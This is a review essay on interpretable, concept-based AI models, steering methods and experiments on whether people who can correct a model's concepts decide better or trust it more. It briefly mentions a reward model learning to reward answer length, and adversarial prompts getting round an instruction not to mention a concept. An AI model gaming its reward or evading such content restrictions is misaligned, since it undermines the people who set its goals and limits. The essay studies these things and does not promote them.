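Developers also train chatbots with a *reward model*, which learns from people's preferences to score answers. Like a driving policy, it can mistake a correlate for a cause. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes robot experiments in which this happened even with many comparisons. If people prefer accurate answers and those answers are usually longer, the reward model may learn to reward length.

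*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) presents Crome, a method for training reward models, which score answers. A language model lists the qualities that ought to affect the score and writes pairs of answers that differ in only one of them. Other pairs differ only in irrelevant ways, such as style, and the reward model learns to treat these as ties. Average accuracy on the benchmark RewardBench rose by up to 5.4% over standard reward models. *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks* (Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues, 2025) instead calculates the reward from named concepts and requests the labels predicted to be most informative. The paper reports that this method learned the concepts from fewer labels without predicting preferences less accurately. It was tested on UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 rather than people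 rated the answers. In both studies, a machine supplied most of what the reward model learned about good answers.

### Would a prompt do as well?

Sun and colleagues list the ordinary language model as having no steerability because it has no concept values to change. They did not test steering it with a request, although a user can ask a chatbot to write about sport.

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering methods on two of Google's Gemma models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters. A language model scored each method on whether the steered model's answers included a given concept and stayed relevant and fluent. Prompting beat every other method, and fine-tuning came second. Methods that changed the model's activations (the numbers it computes as it processes text) did worse, including sparse autoencoders, which split activations into many separate features that people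 or other models then name. However, some simple methods based on activations were good at detecting whether a concept was present.

*Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025), by some of the same researchers, narrowed the gap with prompting by finding a better way to train the internal changes, on models of up to 27 billion parameters. When used to suppress a concept, the internal changes also withstood adversarial prompts that got around an instruction not to mention it. An organisation that must stop users from obtaining certain content therefore has a reason to go beyond prompting, though prompting is usually enough for a person who only wants a different kind of answer.

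Neither benchmark tested Steerling-8B or the models by Sun and colleagues, which were trained with their concepts built in and might respond better to steering. Showing this would require comparing steering in these models with a well-written prompt to an ordinary model of the same size.

### The bitter lesson

In a 2019 essay, *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued that building human knowledge into AI systems helps at first but loses in the long run to general methods that exploit growing computing power. In chess, programs that relied on massive search beat programs designed around how people understand the game. In Go, AlphaGo Zero learned only by playing itself and surpassed an earlier version that had learned partly from human games. Speech recognition and computer vision followed a similar course. On this view, larger models will also make human-provided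 lists of concepts or causes unnecessary.

Advocates can reply that Sutton was writing about performance, whereas they also want control. A hospital might accept a slightly less accurate classifier if doctors could find and correct its mistakes. The strength of this reply depends on how much the methods reduce accuracy and how much control they provide.

| System and task | Who or what chose the concepts | Measure | Comparison | With concepts |
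|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCoBot playing Pong | Researchers | Score (higher is better) | 16.4 | 17.5 |
| CCW-Net driving a racing car | Researchers | Squared error in the actions (lower is better) | 0.0015 | 0.0419 |
| Sun and colleagues, sorting Yelp reviews | ChatGPT | Accuracy | 97.8% | 98.1% |
| Sun and colleagues, writing Yelp reviews | Dataset labels | Perplexity (lower is better) | 6.6 | 13.0 |
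| Steerling-8B | Automated pipeline | Average on seven benchmarks | 57.8 | 51.6 |

The comparison is an ordinary network in the Pong row, CW-Net in the racing row, an ordinary fine-tuned model in the Yelp rows, and the average of six models of similar size in the last row. Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to another language model. Sun and colleagues regard the increase in perplexity as minor because broken text can score around 500.

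Using supplied concepts reduces performance least on narrow tasks. CCW-Net's error was about 28 times CW-Net's, although both cars completed the track. The sorting model lost no accuracy when its concept scores were corrected with the labels. Without that correction, it was 4.7 points less accurate than the ordinary model on the Yelp reviews, which is probably closer to the accuracy lost by using concepts that match their names.

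Steerling-8B is harder to judge because its competitors were trained with two to 16 times as much computing power. Guide Labs emphasises that it beat Llama 2 and an early DeepSeek model, both trained with about twice as much. Its average is higher only because of one test of school mathematics, where it scored 44.4 and the others 13.1 and 17.4. Without this test, its average is 52.9, against 54.0 and 54.6. The research paper *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) says that the last stage of training used extra code and mathematics, which may explain Steerling's higher mathematics score.

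Guide Labs ran a better test by training models with and without the concept module over a thousandfold range of computing power. The models with concepts had a slightly higher loss, and the gap did not grow with scale. If that holds for much larger systems, Sutton's argument does not rule out building in concepts. However, Steerling also uses concepts it learned on its own and a remainder with no names, so it does not rely only on human categories. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues, 2026) goes further and removes the list of concepts. One model describes each picture in ordinary sentences, and another classifies the picture from that description. As systems become more general, their designers leave more of the choice of concepts to machines, roughly as Sutton would have predicted.

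The prompting results are a more serious problem for the reply because they suggest that general methods can give better control as well as better accuracy. A larger language model usually follows instructions better, and nobody has to build concepts into it first. But an instruction helps only once somebody knows what to ask for. Researchers had used Pong as a test for years before Delfosse and colleagues read their agent's decision tree and found that the agent was following the opponent.

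## Experiments on whether people decide better when they can correct concepts

Unlike a program that simulates corrections, a person has to spot the wrong concept, change its value, and decide whether to believe the model's new answer. Few experiments have tested whether correcting concepts helps people make better decisions. In the largest experiment, people did better with a model's help than without it, but being able to correct the model's concepts added little.

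### Emails and sparrows

Bogani and colleagues recruited people in the UK online for two experiments. They analysed the answers of 705 participants after excluding those who failed attention checks or kept leaving the page. In one experiment, 363 people judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent. In the other, 342 people judged whether a photograph showed a Le Conte's sparrow or a Savannah sparrow.

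The researchers chose tasks that differ in how familiar they are to most people and how easy their concepts are to judge. Most people are used to judging emails, but they may disagree about whether one has an "operational tone". A striped chest is something anyone can look for, even though few people know these sparrows. When two of the researchers labelled the concepts separately, they agreed on 90% of the labels for the birds and 74% for the emails.

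For each task, they trained a concept bottleneck model with six concepts, three pointing to each answer. Participants received one of four levels of support:

- no support
- the model's answer
- the answer and the six concepts, in blue if the model had detected them and grey if not
- the same display, but with concepts that participants could switch on or off to see whether the answer changed.

Each participant judged ten items. The model was right about eight of them, and no participant learned which. The five most accurate people in each group won £5.

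| Support | Emails judged correctly | Sparrows identified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Answer only | 81% | 79% |
| Answer and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Answer and correctable concepts | 83% | 83% |

A difference is statistically significant if chance alone would rarely produce one as large. The usual threshold is 5%, which Bogani and colleagues made stricter to allow for the number of comparisons. In the email experiment, all three kinds of support were significantly better than none, but they did not differ significantly from each other. In the sparrow experiment, the two displays with concepts were significantly better than no support, while the answer alone was not. But neither display was significantly better than the answer alone, so the sparrow experiment does not show that concepts helped more than a bare answer. Correctable concepts did not do significantly better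 than fixed ones in either experiment.

The model alone would have scored 80% on these items. People who saw its concepts scored 82 or 83%, slightly more than both the model and unaided people. Gaube and colleagues call such a result synergy, but Bogani and colleagues did not test whether the lead over the model could be due to chance.

Overseers matter most when the model is wrong. On the emails that the model misjudged, people who saw only its answer were right 55% of the time, significantly less often than those who also saw concepts they could not correct (68%). People who could correct the concepts did not do significantly better than those who saw only the answer.

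The results were less encouraging for the sparrows that the model misidentified. Judging from the overall figures, people got roughly 70% of these birds right without support, about half with fixed concepts, and 60% with correctable concepts. None of these differences was significant, though the one between no support and fixed concepts came close. The benefit of the concepts came from the birds that the model identified correctly, where accuracy rose from 74% without support to about 90% as people became better at accepting the model's right answers. There is no sign that the concepts helped people reject wrong answers.

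### The people who never changed a concept

About a third of the people who could correct concepts never did (31 of 87 with the emails and 30 of 86 with the sparrows). The others used the feature fairly sensibly. Across the whole group, people changed 33% of the wrong concept values and 5% of the right ones for the sparrows, compared with 22% and 9% for the emails.

With the sparrows, people were right 88% of the time when they had changed at least one concept and 79% when they had changed none. With the emails, they were right 82% of the time when they had changed at least one concept and 83% when they had changed none. The sparrow result is the best evidence in either experiment that corrections help, and the analysis accounted for differences in people's skill and in the difficulty of the photographs. But people chose when to make corrections, and they may have made them when they could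 see the bird's features clearly and would have identified it anyway.

Bogani and colleagues repeated the sparrow analysis without the 30 people who had changed nothing. This raised the accuracy of the group that could correct concepts from 83% to 86%, significantly higher than the 79% accuracy of the group that saw only the answer (p = 0.049).

This comparison is no longer fair, because of *self-selection*. The researchers assigned people to the groups largely at random, so each group should have contained a similar mix of careful and careless people. The 30 who changed nothing must have scored about 77%, and some were probably answering without much thought. The answer-only group presumably contained similar people, but nobody can identify them, because that group had no concepts to change. Removing such people from only one group makes that group look better even if being able to correct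 concepts doesn't help.

Bogani and colleagues acknowledge this but doubt that it explains the whole improvement, since the same exclusion brought no comparable gain with the emails. Their tables weaken this argument. These compare each group's odds of a right answer (right answers divided by wrong ones) with those of unaided people. The exclusion raised the ratio between the two odds from 1.98 to 2.69 for the sparrows and from 1.65 to 2.04 for the emails, where changing a concept made no difference to accuracy. The results for everyone in the group better indicate what a clinic should expect, because it can't dismiss the doctors who ignore a feature.

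The researchers excluded 209 of the 551 participants in the sparrow experiment, many of them from the group without support. To keep the groups similar in size, they stopped assigning people entirely at random after the first 400. The results were the same for those 400 alone.

### A small fall in trust

Participants with a model's support also answered eight questions about their trust in it. The average did not differ significantly between the groups in either experiment. After the researchers excluded people who never changed a concept, the groups did differ on one question, which was whether the system could do the task better than a human novice. In one experiment, the median rating on a scale from 1 to 7 was 3.5 for people who had corrected concepts and 4 for those who saw only the model's answer. In the sparrow experiment, the medians were 4 and 5.

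This is one question out of eight, and the comparison has the same self-selection problem. Still, the same question stood out in both experiments. A slightly lower rating may also be reasonable, since people who correct a model see more of its mistakes.

A further analysis of the sparrow photographs looked at how people reacted to wrong concepts when the model's answer was right. Each additional error seemed to make people less likely to accept the answer if they couldn't change the concepts, but not if they could. The difference between the groups was only just statistically significant, and no photograph in the analysis had more than two errors. The result suggests that a visible mistake can make people less willing to accept a correct answer, and that letting them fix the mistake may prevent this.

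### Skin photographs and blackjack

Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) had already tried concept corrections with far fewer people in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*. In their first experiment, 12 clinicians with dermatology expertise each diagnosed ten skin photographs as melanoma or seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. The model was right about seven of the ten. It displayed 22 concepts, such as "plaque" and "scale", each with a slider from 0 to 1. One group of clinicians also saw heat maps of the regions the model had used.

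Seven clinicians made 93 corrections between them. They diagnosed 78.6% of the photographs correctly, compared with 78.0% for the five who made none. With only twelve clinicians, the experiment could have detected only a very large difference. All of them had the model's answer and could correct its concepts, so the experiment also can't show whether the model helped them.

In the second experiment, 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played blackjack, a card game in which players try to get close to a total of 21 without going over. After one game alone, each person played 14 games with a model that recommended whether to take another card, stop or surrender. Furby and colleagues counted a move as right if it matched a published strategy, since even good players lose when the cards are bad.

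One of their two models recommended the right move for 98.9% of test hands. The other did so for 81.3%, because they had trained it on cards with a different design for the aces and sevens. They formed four groups of 13 for each model, including one that saw heat maps and could also correct concepts. The table shows the results for the other three groups.

| What players had | Right moves, accurate model | Right moves, less accurate model |
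|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 84.6% | 78.1% |
| Recommendation and concepts | 91.0% | 81.4% |
| Correctable concepts, but made no corrections | 86.6% | 75.7% |
| Correctable concepts, and made corrections | 83.8% | 84.3% |

Showing players the concepts led to significantly more right moves than showing the recommendation alone (p = 0.042). Furby and colleagues found no significant improvement from correcting the concepts, whether they compared players who made corrections with those who chose not to or with those who couldn't. Only 23 of the 52 players who could correct concepts did so, which leaves about six people in each group that made corrections. The seemingly large gain with the less accurate model could easily be due to chance, and self-selection also affects it.

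Seeing the concepts seems to have mattered more than changing them in this experiment and the one by Bogani and colleagues. Bogani and colleagues also describe a 2023 experiment by Das and colleagues, in which concept explanations helped people get better at two games that they then played without support. Those players couldn't correct anything, so the concepts probably worked as a teaching aid.

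### Agreement is not the same as trust

Furby and colleagues measured trust by how often clinicians agreed with the model. When clinicians made no corrections, they agreed with the model on 82% of photographs, though it was right on only 70%. When they made corrections, they agreed with its original diagnosis on 66%. Furby and colleagues conclude that corrections aligned trust with the model's accuracy.

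That doesn't follow from the percentages alone. Suppose a model is right about seven photographs in ten. A doctor who accepts the seven right answers and rejects the three wrong ones agrees with it 70% of the time and diagnoses all ten photographs correctly. A doctor who accepts the three wrong answers and only four of the right ones also agrees with it 70% of the time, but diagnoses only four correctly. In the experiment, clinicians who made corrections were hardly more accurate than those who didn't.

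In the blackjack experiment, players agreed with the model on 87% of the moves where they made corrections and 77% of the moves where they didn't. But this measure includes agreement with recommendations the model gave after a correction. A player who disagrees with the model can move the sliders until it recommends what she already wanted to do, and her move then counts as agreement. Agreement with the original recommendation was 77% in both cases. The extra agreement may therefore mean that players changed the model's recommendations to match their own choices, not that they trusted it more.

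An error in the paper also affects how to judge the players' trust. Its results section gives the accuracy of the two models' recommendations as 99.8% and 96.4%, but according to its description of the models, these are the accuracies of their concepts. The less accurate model's recommendations were right only 81.3% of the time. Players agreed with them about 75% of the time, which would look like far too little trust if the model's recommendations were 96% accurate, but doesn't given their actual accuracy.

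### Why better concepts did not give better answers

In the skin experiment and with the less accurate blackjack model, people's corrections generally improved the accuracy of the concept values or left it about the same. But the skin model's diagnoses mostly did not improve, and they got worse as people made more corrections. Only the less accurate blackjack model gave equally good or better recommendations after people corrected its concepts.

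Furby and colleagues suggest that people and the models relied on different concepts. The clinicians' 93 corrections changed the diagnosis only 14 times. A dermatologist may consider it very important whether a growth is scaly, but if the model gives "scale" almost no weight, correcting it makes the list of concepts more accurate without changing the diagnosis.

A true correction can even turn a right answer into a wrong one, when two errors had cancelled each other out. Take the invented skin classifier, which predicts melanoma when its weighted sum is above zero. Suppose a melanoma has a ragged border and only one colour, but the model gives 0.2 for the border and 1 for the colours:

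$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{No corrections:}\quad & 3(0.2) + 2(1) - 2.5 = 0.1 && \text{melanoma}\\
\text{Colours corrected:}\quad & 3(0.2) + 2(0) - 2.5 = -1.9 && \text{benign}\\
\text{Both corrected:}\quad & 3(1) + 2(0) - 2.5 = 0.5 && \text{melanoma}
\end{aligned}
$$

If a doctor notices and corrects only the mistake about the colours, the list of concepts becomes more accurate but the diagnosis gets worse. Verghese and colleagues found in their simulations that partial corrections caused the same kind of harm.

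The blackjack concepts probably made partial corrections especially risky. If the model predicts a total of 16 when the total is 15, the player has to raise "total is 15" and lower "total is 16". If she does only one, the concepts describe a hand with two totals or none, and the training data probably included no such hand.

People also used the sliders to explore. Furby and colleagues classified about half of the clinicians' changes and two thirds of the players' as experiments rather than attempts to correct an error. Players later reversed 60 of their 243 changes. An experiment can help a person understand the model even if it temporarily makes a concept value wrong. But sliders also allow values such as 0.6 for "the dealer has a ten", which is hard to interpret because the dealer either has a ten or does not. Bogani and colleagues avoided this by only letting people switch concepts on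 or off.

Letting people guide a model by means other than changing concepts may not improve their decisions. Furby and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Nguyen and colleagues in which some participants could choose which parts of a picture an image classifier used. These participants labelled 72.7% of the pictures correctly, compared with 73.6% for people who received fixed predictions, and they often agreed with the model's predictions whether those were right or wrong.

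### Concepts that people choose themselves

All these participants worked with concepts that somebody else had chosen. People might make better corrections with their own concepts, but those concepts may not suit the model. Furby and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Barker and colleagues in which people named the concepts they saw in each example. The concepts varied widely from person to person, and a model that used them made worse predictions than one that used concepts it had identified itself.

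Participants in a 2023 study by Ramaswamy and colleagues preferred to see no more than 32 concepts, according to Furby and colleagues. Koh and colleagues' bird model had 112. Bogani and colleagues used only six to make the task easier, and Furby and colleagues put theirs in a scrollable list. But using fewer concepts can make a model less accurate, as it did with Espinosa Zarlenga's 22 bird concepts.

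People can do well with their own concepts when the task is to judge what they like. *Editable User Profiles for Controllable Text Recommendations* (Mysore, Jasim and colleagues, 2023) presents LACE, a system that recommends research papers. LACE compares a large set of phrases with papers the user has chosen, then selects a short list of phrases to describe the user's interests. Users can add, delete or rename phrases, and can ask for recommendations that focus on a phrase or exclude it.

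The same phrase can mean different things to different people, so LACE fills each one with content from the user's own papers. It turns every sentence $j$ of those papers into a list of numbers, $s_j$, and divides the sentences among the phrases. If $Q_{ji}$ is the share of sentence $j$ that goes to phrase $i$, the phrase's value is a weighted average:

$$
V_i = \frac{\sum_j Q_{ji}\, s_j}{\sum_j Q_{ji}}
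$$

Suppose the phrase "online privacy" is assigned all of one sentence, represented by the numbers (1, 0), and half of another, represented by (0, 1). Its value is the weighted average, (0.67, 0.33). The system recommends papers whose sentences are close to the values of such phrases. If the user renames the phrase "medical privacy", LACE divides the sentences among the phrases again, which changes the value and therefore the recommendations.

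Mysore and colleagues first simulated some of these edits. A measure of how well the recommendations covered a phrase rose from 36.7 to 49.8 after a request for more of it and fell to 25.9 after a request for less. Replacing a phrase with a synonym made almost no difference, as it should.

Twenty computer science researchers then used LACE for up to 25 minutes, adjusting their phrases and saving the papers that interested them. On average, each deleted about five phrases and added one before starting to adjust the recommendations. The edits brought improvements of 20 to 47% on three measures of how high the interesting papers ranked.

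The same researchers also used a system without phrases, where they could only exclude some of the papers it had started from. This improved the same measures by 18 to 40%, which was not significantly different from the gain with phrases. The experiment shows that people can improve their recommendations by giving feedback, but not that named concepts are the best way to give it. Mysore and colleagues had also deliberately started both systems with some unwanted papers, which left plenty of room for improvement.

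A researcher is the best judge of which papers interest her, so what she tells a recommender about her interests is rarely wrong, whereas a doctor correcting a diagnostic model can be mistaken about a mole. The success of LACE is therefore stronger evidence that people can use such controls than that their corrections are right.

Researchers often test newer systems of this kind without human participants. *CLEAR* (2026), which describes an editable profile for a recommender already in use, distinguishes LACE, which used direct edits, from earlier systems that simulated them. *Controllable and Content-Based Recommendations* (2026) reports that changes to a written profile moved recommendations of clothes, films and music in the intended direction. This is good evidence that the recommendations can be controlled, but it doesn't show whether users would be happier with them.

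### Causal diagrams and existing beliefs

*How causal information affects decisions* (Zheng, Marsh and colleagues, 2020) tested whether people make better everyday decisions when they see a causal diagram. The participants did not correct a model, but they had to read the diagram and reconcile it with what they already believed, as people must do before they can correct a causal graph.

In the first experiment, 1,718 people in the United States advised a student who wanted to avoid putting on weight at college. They could recommend taking a weekend walk, eating a healthy diet, watching less television or avoiding her friends. The researchers counted diet as the right answer because it affects weight most directly. Some participants saw an accurate account of what affects weight, as text or as a diagram with arrows.

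| Information | Chose the right answer |
|---|---|
| None | 88.8% |
| Text | 82.7% |
| Diagram | 80.1% |

Both kinds of information significantly reduced the share of right answers. People who said the diagram had helped them did no better than people who said it had not.

In the second experiment, participants chose among four suggestions for a man with type 2 diabetes who was going out for hamburgers with friends. The best was to order a chicken salad and go for a bike ride, because it combined diet with exercise. Among people without diabetes, the diagram raised the share of correct answers from 69.9% to 86.6%. Among those with type 2 diabetes, 8 of 13 answered correctly without the diagram and 5 of 10 with it.

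According to the paper's abstract, people with experience of diabetes do worse with causal information, but with only 23 such people, the drop was not statistically significant. There is stronger evidence that a diagram helped people with an unfamiliar question and hindered them with a familiar one. Zheng and colleagues replicated both results with new participants.

In that repeat, the diagram also changed how confident people were. The share who felt very confident about the weight question fell from 83% to 70%. Among people without diabetes, the share who felt very confident about the diabetes question rose from 42% to 69%. Zheng and colleagues suggest that people who already have an explanation in mind struggle to combine it with a new one. After a fourth experiment, they concluded that familiarity with a topic might matter more than real knowledge of it. Consistent with this, *Causal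 information changes how we reason* cites research in which people's beliefs affected which options they considered reasonable, even when the beliefs were wrong.

Something other than existing beliefs may explain the results, because the two questions differed in more than familiarity. Nearly nine in ten people got the weight question right unaided, so the diagram could not raise accuracy much. It may also have drawn attention to weaker options, since more people recommended the walk and the share who told the student to avoid her friends rose from 0.9% to 4.4%. The best answer to the diabetes question covered two causes, which a diagram makes easy to see.

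*Less is more* points out that much of the earlier research on causal reasoning used relationships that were new to participants. That research therefore can't show how experts respond to diagrams of their own field. None of these experiments tested people in the position of a dermatologist reviewing a causal graph of skin disease, who is highly familiar with the topic but also has real knowledge of it, and whose task is to find the mistakes in the graph.

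### How people compare with simulated corrections

Bogani and colleagues also measured how accurate their models became when all six concepts had their annotated values, as if a program had corrected them.

| | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone, all test items | 92.3% | 81.4% |
| Model with perfect concepts, all test items | 93% | 100% |
| People who saw only the answer | 81% | 79% |
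| People who could correct concepts | 83% | 83% |

The upper two rows cover 1,000 emails and 59 photographs. Participants judged smaller selections, in which the researchers had fixed the model's accuracy at 80%, so the upper and lower rows are not directly comparable. The upper rows do show why the emails were a poor test of corrections, since even perfect corrections would have improved the email model by less than one percentage point on the full set.

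With the sparrows, perfect concepts removed every error, but the bird annotations describe the species, so copying them into the model effectively gives it the answer. People who could correct concepts were only four points more accurate than people who saw just the answer, and that difference was not significant.

People also left most errors alone. They changed a third of the wrong sparrow concepts, while a program changes all of them, and they sometimes changed correct ones. If 10 values in a list of 100 were wrong, people would fix about three errors and introduce four or five at the rates in the sparrow experiment. At the rates for the emails, they would fix two and introduce eight. The changes would make the list more accurate only if more than about 13% of the sparrow values, or 29% of the email values, were wrong at the start. People probably made some of these changes just to see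 what would happen, which the instructions encouraged, so the calculation may underestimate how well they can correct errors.

The names of the concepts may have caused some of the apparent mistakes. The researchers renamed several of the dataset's concepts to make them easier to understand. "Brown crown" became "crested head", which the instructions explained as a small tuft of feathers, and a concept about the colour of the nape became one about the eyebrow. The model had learned to detect the original properties, so a participant who saw no tuft and switched off "crested head" gave the model false information about the colour of the crown.

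The two kinds of experiment also measure different things. In their simulations, Koh and colleagues measured the model's accuracy after a program corrected its concepts, with no person making a final decision. Bogani and colleagues measured the accuracy of the person, who could correct every concept and then ignore the model's new answer, or reach the right answer without correcting any.

The volunteers in Yuksekgonul and colleagues' study, who removed unsuitable concepts from a model, came closer to what a program can achieve. But the errors they were correcting were easy to spot, and each removal applied to a whole class of pictures. A sparrow expert might do almost as well if she could look for such errors across many photographs instead of checking six values on each one.

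## Experiments on trust and perceived control

Bogani and colleagues found that being able to correct concepts had little effect on people's trust in the model. Other researchers have let people change a system in different ways, such as adjusting its forecasts or redrawing its boxes. Some found that this raised trust, and others found that it lowered trust.

### A forecast people could adjust

People often abandon a forecasting algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even if it is more accurate than they are. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) tested whether people would be more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts. Participants used nine facts about each of 20 high school students to predict the student's percentile on a maths test. The researchers told all participants that a statistical model for the same task was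 off by 17.5 percentiles on average. More accurate forecasts earned a larger bonus.

Most of the 288 people in the first study had to decide in advance whether to rely on the model or on their own judgment. Only 32% chose the model when they could not change its forecasts. When they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, 76% chose it, and when they could overrule 10 of the 20 forecasts, 73% did.

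The second study, with 816 people online, varied the size of the permitted adjustment.

| Largest adjustment allowed | Chose the model | Average adjustment by those who chose it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | – |
| 2 percentiles | 68% | 1.3 |
| 5 percentiles | 71% | 2.6 |
| 10 percentiles | 71% | 5.0 |

Being able to adjust the forecasts mattered, but how much people could adjust them made no significant difference. An adjustment of two percentiles can barely improve a model with a typical error of 17.5 percentiles. If the model places a student at the 60th percentile and the true figure is the 80th, the adjustment can raise the forecast only to the 62nd.

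People who could adjust the model's forecasts were more accurate overall, but only because more of them used the model. In the third study, the researchers assigned 818 people to a method for their first ten forecasts. Those who had to use the model's forecasts unchanged made significantly smaller errors than those who could change them freely, but were less satisfied.

Everyone then learned how far off their forecasts had been and chose a method for ten more. Of those who had been able to adjust the model's forecasts, 30% chose to use the model unchanged, compared with 12% of those who had had no say. The first group also had more confidence in the model relative to themselves. Dietvorst and colleagues note that this may be because people who had no say made no forecasts of their own in the first round, so they never found out how inaccurate they would have been.

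The preference for adjustable forecasts also applies to forecasts made by other people. In a further study, letting participants adjust forecasts by five percentiles increased the share who chose the algorithm from 46% to 69%, and the share who chose another person's forecasts from 21% to 41%.

### Eighteen errors in ninety images

*Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2020) found that correcting a system lowered users' trust in it. The researchers showed 153 online workers 90 photographs in three rounds, with boxes presented as a system's detections of human faces. They had prepared the boxes by hand and included 18 errors, which were either missed faces or boxes around something else.

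All participants judged whether each result was right. One group also had to delete wrong boxes and draw missing ones. The researchers told this group that the system would learn from the corrections, and made them wait 45 seconds between rounds while it supposedly learned. They corrected the system's final output, not concepts it used to reach an answer.

Nothing the participants did affected later images. The researchers had decided beforehand that accuracy would rise from 70% to 90% for some, fall from 90% to 70% for others, and stay at 80% for the rest. Everyone saw 18 errors in total.

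People who corrected the boxes agreed less with statements such as "The system performs reliably" and gave lower estimates of its accuracy, whether or not the system improved. The effects were small. The difference between the groups accounted for about 5% of the variation in trust and 3.5% of the variation in accuracy estimates. People noticed when the system got better or worse, but neither change significantly affected their trust.

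Honeycutt and colleagues had expected trust to rise when the system seemed to respond. In earlier research on teams, people trusted a leader more if the leader considered their input and less if the leader ignored it. The researchers suggest that redrawing a box takes longer than agreeing with one, which makes the errors more memorable. People may also have resented the extra work. The experiment cannot separate these explanations from the effects of waiting or of believing that the system was learning, because only the people who corrected boxes did either.

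### Faces and textbooks

Six years later, the same researchers tried to separate the act of correcting a system from the belief that the corrections change it. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026) reports three experiments. In the first, 107 people judged the same kind of face detector, always 80% accurate. Some only marked results as right or wrong, while others also redrew the boxes. Within each group, some people heard that the system would update, and others heard that researchers would use the answers for quality control.

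Redrawing boxes had no significant effect on trust. Its effect on estimated accuracy was borderline (p = 0.050), and the researchers did not count it as significant. Compared with people who only marked results, people who redrew boxes thought the system had changed for the worse, but this difference accounted for only 3.7% of the variation in ratings. Hearing that the system would update made no significant difference to any measure.

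The paper's abstract nevertheless states that feedback lowered trust and perceived accuracy. The evidence for this comes from the 2020 experiment. The new experiment is not an independent test, because it reuses data from 2020 for two of its four groups. It was also smaller, so it could have missed an effect of the size found in 2020.

The other two experiments used a simple classifier that predicted whether a passage came from a history or a computer science textbook. It listed the five words that most influenced each answer. Participants reviewed 45 passages, of which the classifier got 80% right. Some gave no feedback, others corrected its answers, and a third group also edited the list of words. The classifier did not use any of the feedback. Giving feedback had no significant effect on participants' trust in the classifier or their estimates of its accuracy, either among 144 online workers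 or among 94 students who saw the passages in varying orders.

Honeycutt and colleagues attribute the difference to how objective the feedback was. A face is either in the picture or not, so redrawing a box only corrects the system's error. Choosing the five most important words is partly a matter of opinion, so editing the list may feel more like teaching the system one's own way of thinking.

This is plausible, but no experiment varied only subjectivity. Unlike the face detector, the textbook classifier also explained its answers. Finding a significant effect in one experiment but not in another does not show that the two effects differ, especially when the 2026 face experiment found no significant effect on trust either.

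People's estimates of accuracy also changed in ways unrelated to feedback. Between the first and last rounds, their estimates fell for the face detector and rose for the text classifier. Both systems stayed at 80% accuracy, so a user's impression of improvement is poor evidence that a system is improving.

### Advice in everyday terms

In these experiments, the system ignored what people told it. But *LIMEADE* (Lee, Downey and colleagues, 2020) gave people real influence over a working recommender of research papers. It aimed to let users advise an *opaque* model, one whose workings are too complex for people to follow. The recommender represents each paper as a long list of numbers, none of which stands for a topic such as "agents", so a user who wants more papers about agents has no setting to change.

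LIMEADE turns her request into an invented training example. A separate, simpler model lists four terms to explain each recommendation, and she can click thumbs up or thumbs down beside any of them. The program then finds the 100 papers in which that term is most prominent and averages their lists of numbers:

$$
\tilde{e} = \frac{1}{100}\sum_{p\,\in\,\text{top 100}} e(p)
$$

Here $e(p)$ is the list for paper $p$. The program adds $\tilde{e}$ to the papers she has rated, as if she had given it a thumbs up or thumbs down, and retrains the recommender. It should then rank papers close to $\tilde{e}$ higher or lower accordingly, though nobody has worked out how the model represents "agents".

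Twenty-one people who read computer science papers spent up to ten minutes with each of two versions of the recommender, in varying order. Both versions let them ask for more or fewer papers like a given one, but only the LIMEADE version showed terms and let people rate them.

| Which system ... | With LIMEADE | Without |
|---|---|---|
| gave more control? | 21 | 0 |
| was more transparent? | 18 | 3 |
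| was less likely to miss relevant papers? | 18 | 3 |
| did you trust more? | 17 | 4 |
| was more intuitive? | 9 | 12 |

Participants also gave the LIMEADE version a higher overall rating, 3.85 out of 5 against 3.38. But when they rated new recommendations without knowing which version had produced them, the version without LIMEADE scored slightly higher, though the difference was not significant. The added control was real, since rating a term did change the recommendations (too much, four participants complained), but it didn't measurably improve them.

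Lee and colleagues found that adding the rated terms slightly improved rankings in the records of 30 recommendation feeds that people had set up for themselves. A measure of ranking quality rose from 0.884 to 0.899 with only two rated papers, and from 0.908 to 0.913 with ten. Advice seems to help most before the system has learned much from examples.

The experiment has two limitations as evidence about trust. The version without LIMEADE lacked explanations as well as advice, so either could have caused the difference. Participants also tried both versions before choosing between them, so they may have guessed which answer the researchers hoped for.

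### Explanations with and without feedback

Combining explanations with feedback can help people control a model. In *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to personalize interactive machine learning*, Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015) tested EluciDebug, the email sorter whose users can change how much each word counts. According to the paper's abstract, EluciDebug increased people's understanding of the system by 52% and let them correct its mistakes up to twice as efficiently as with a traditional learning system. These results don't measure trust, and people who understand a system better may trust it less.

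*No Explainability without Accountability* (Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues, 2020) reports two experiments, each with 180 online workers, on how explanations and feedback separately affect attitudes. Participants imagined having to sort their boss's emails into "hockey" and "baseball" and reviewed a model's answers for 20 messages. Half saw the three words that had most influenced each answer. Some participants gave no feedback, some corrected or confirmed the model's answers, and some named three words that the model should use.

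The first experiment used a weak model that got five of the 20 emails wrong. Explanations lowered trust and made people more frustrated, probably because they exposed the model's poor reasoning. Both kinds of feedback raised trust and reduced frustration. Yet people who suggested words rated the model's ability to tell hockey from baseball lower than people who gave no feedback did.

The second experiment used a stronger model that got only two emails wrong. Here the effect of feedback on trust depended on whether people also saw explanations. People who had to suggest words without seeing the model's own words trusted the model less than people who neither gave feedback nor saw explanations.

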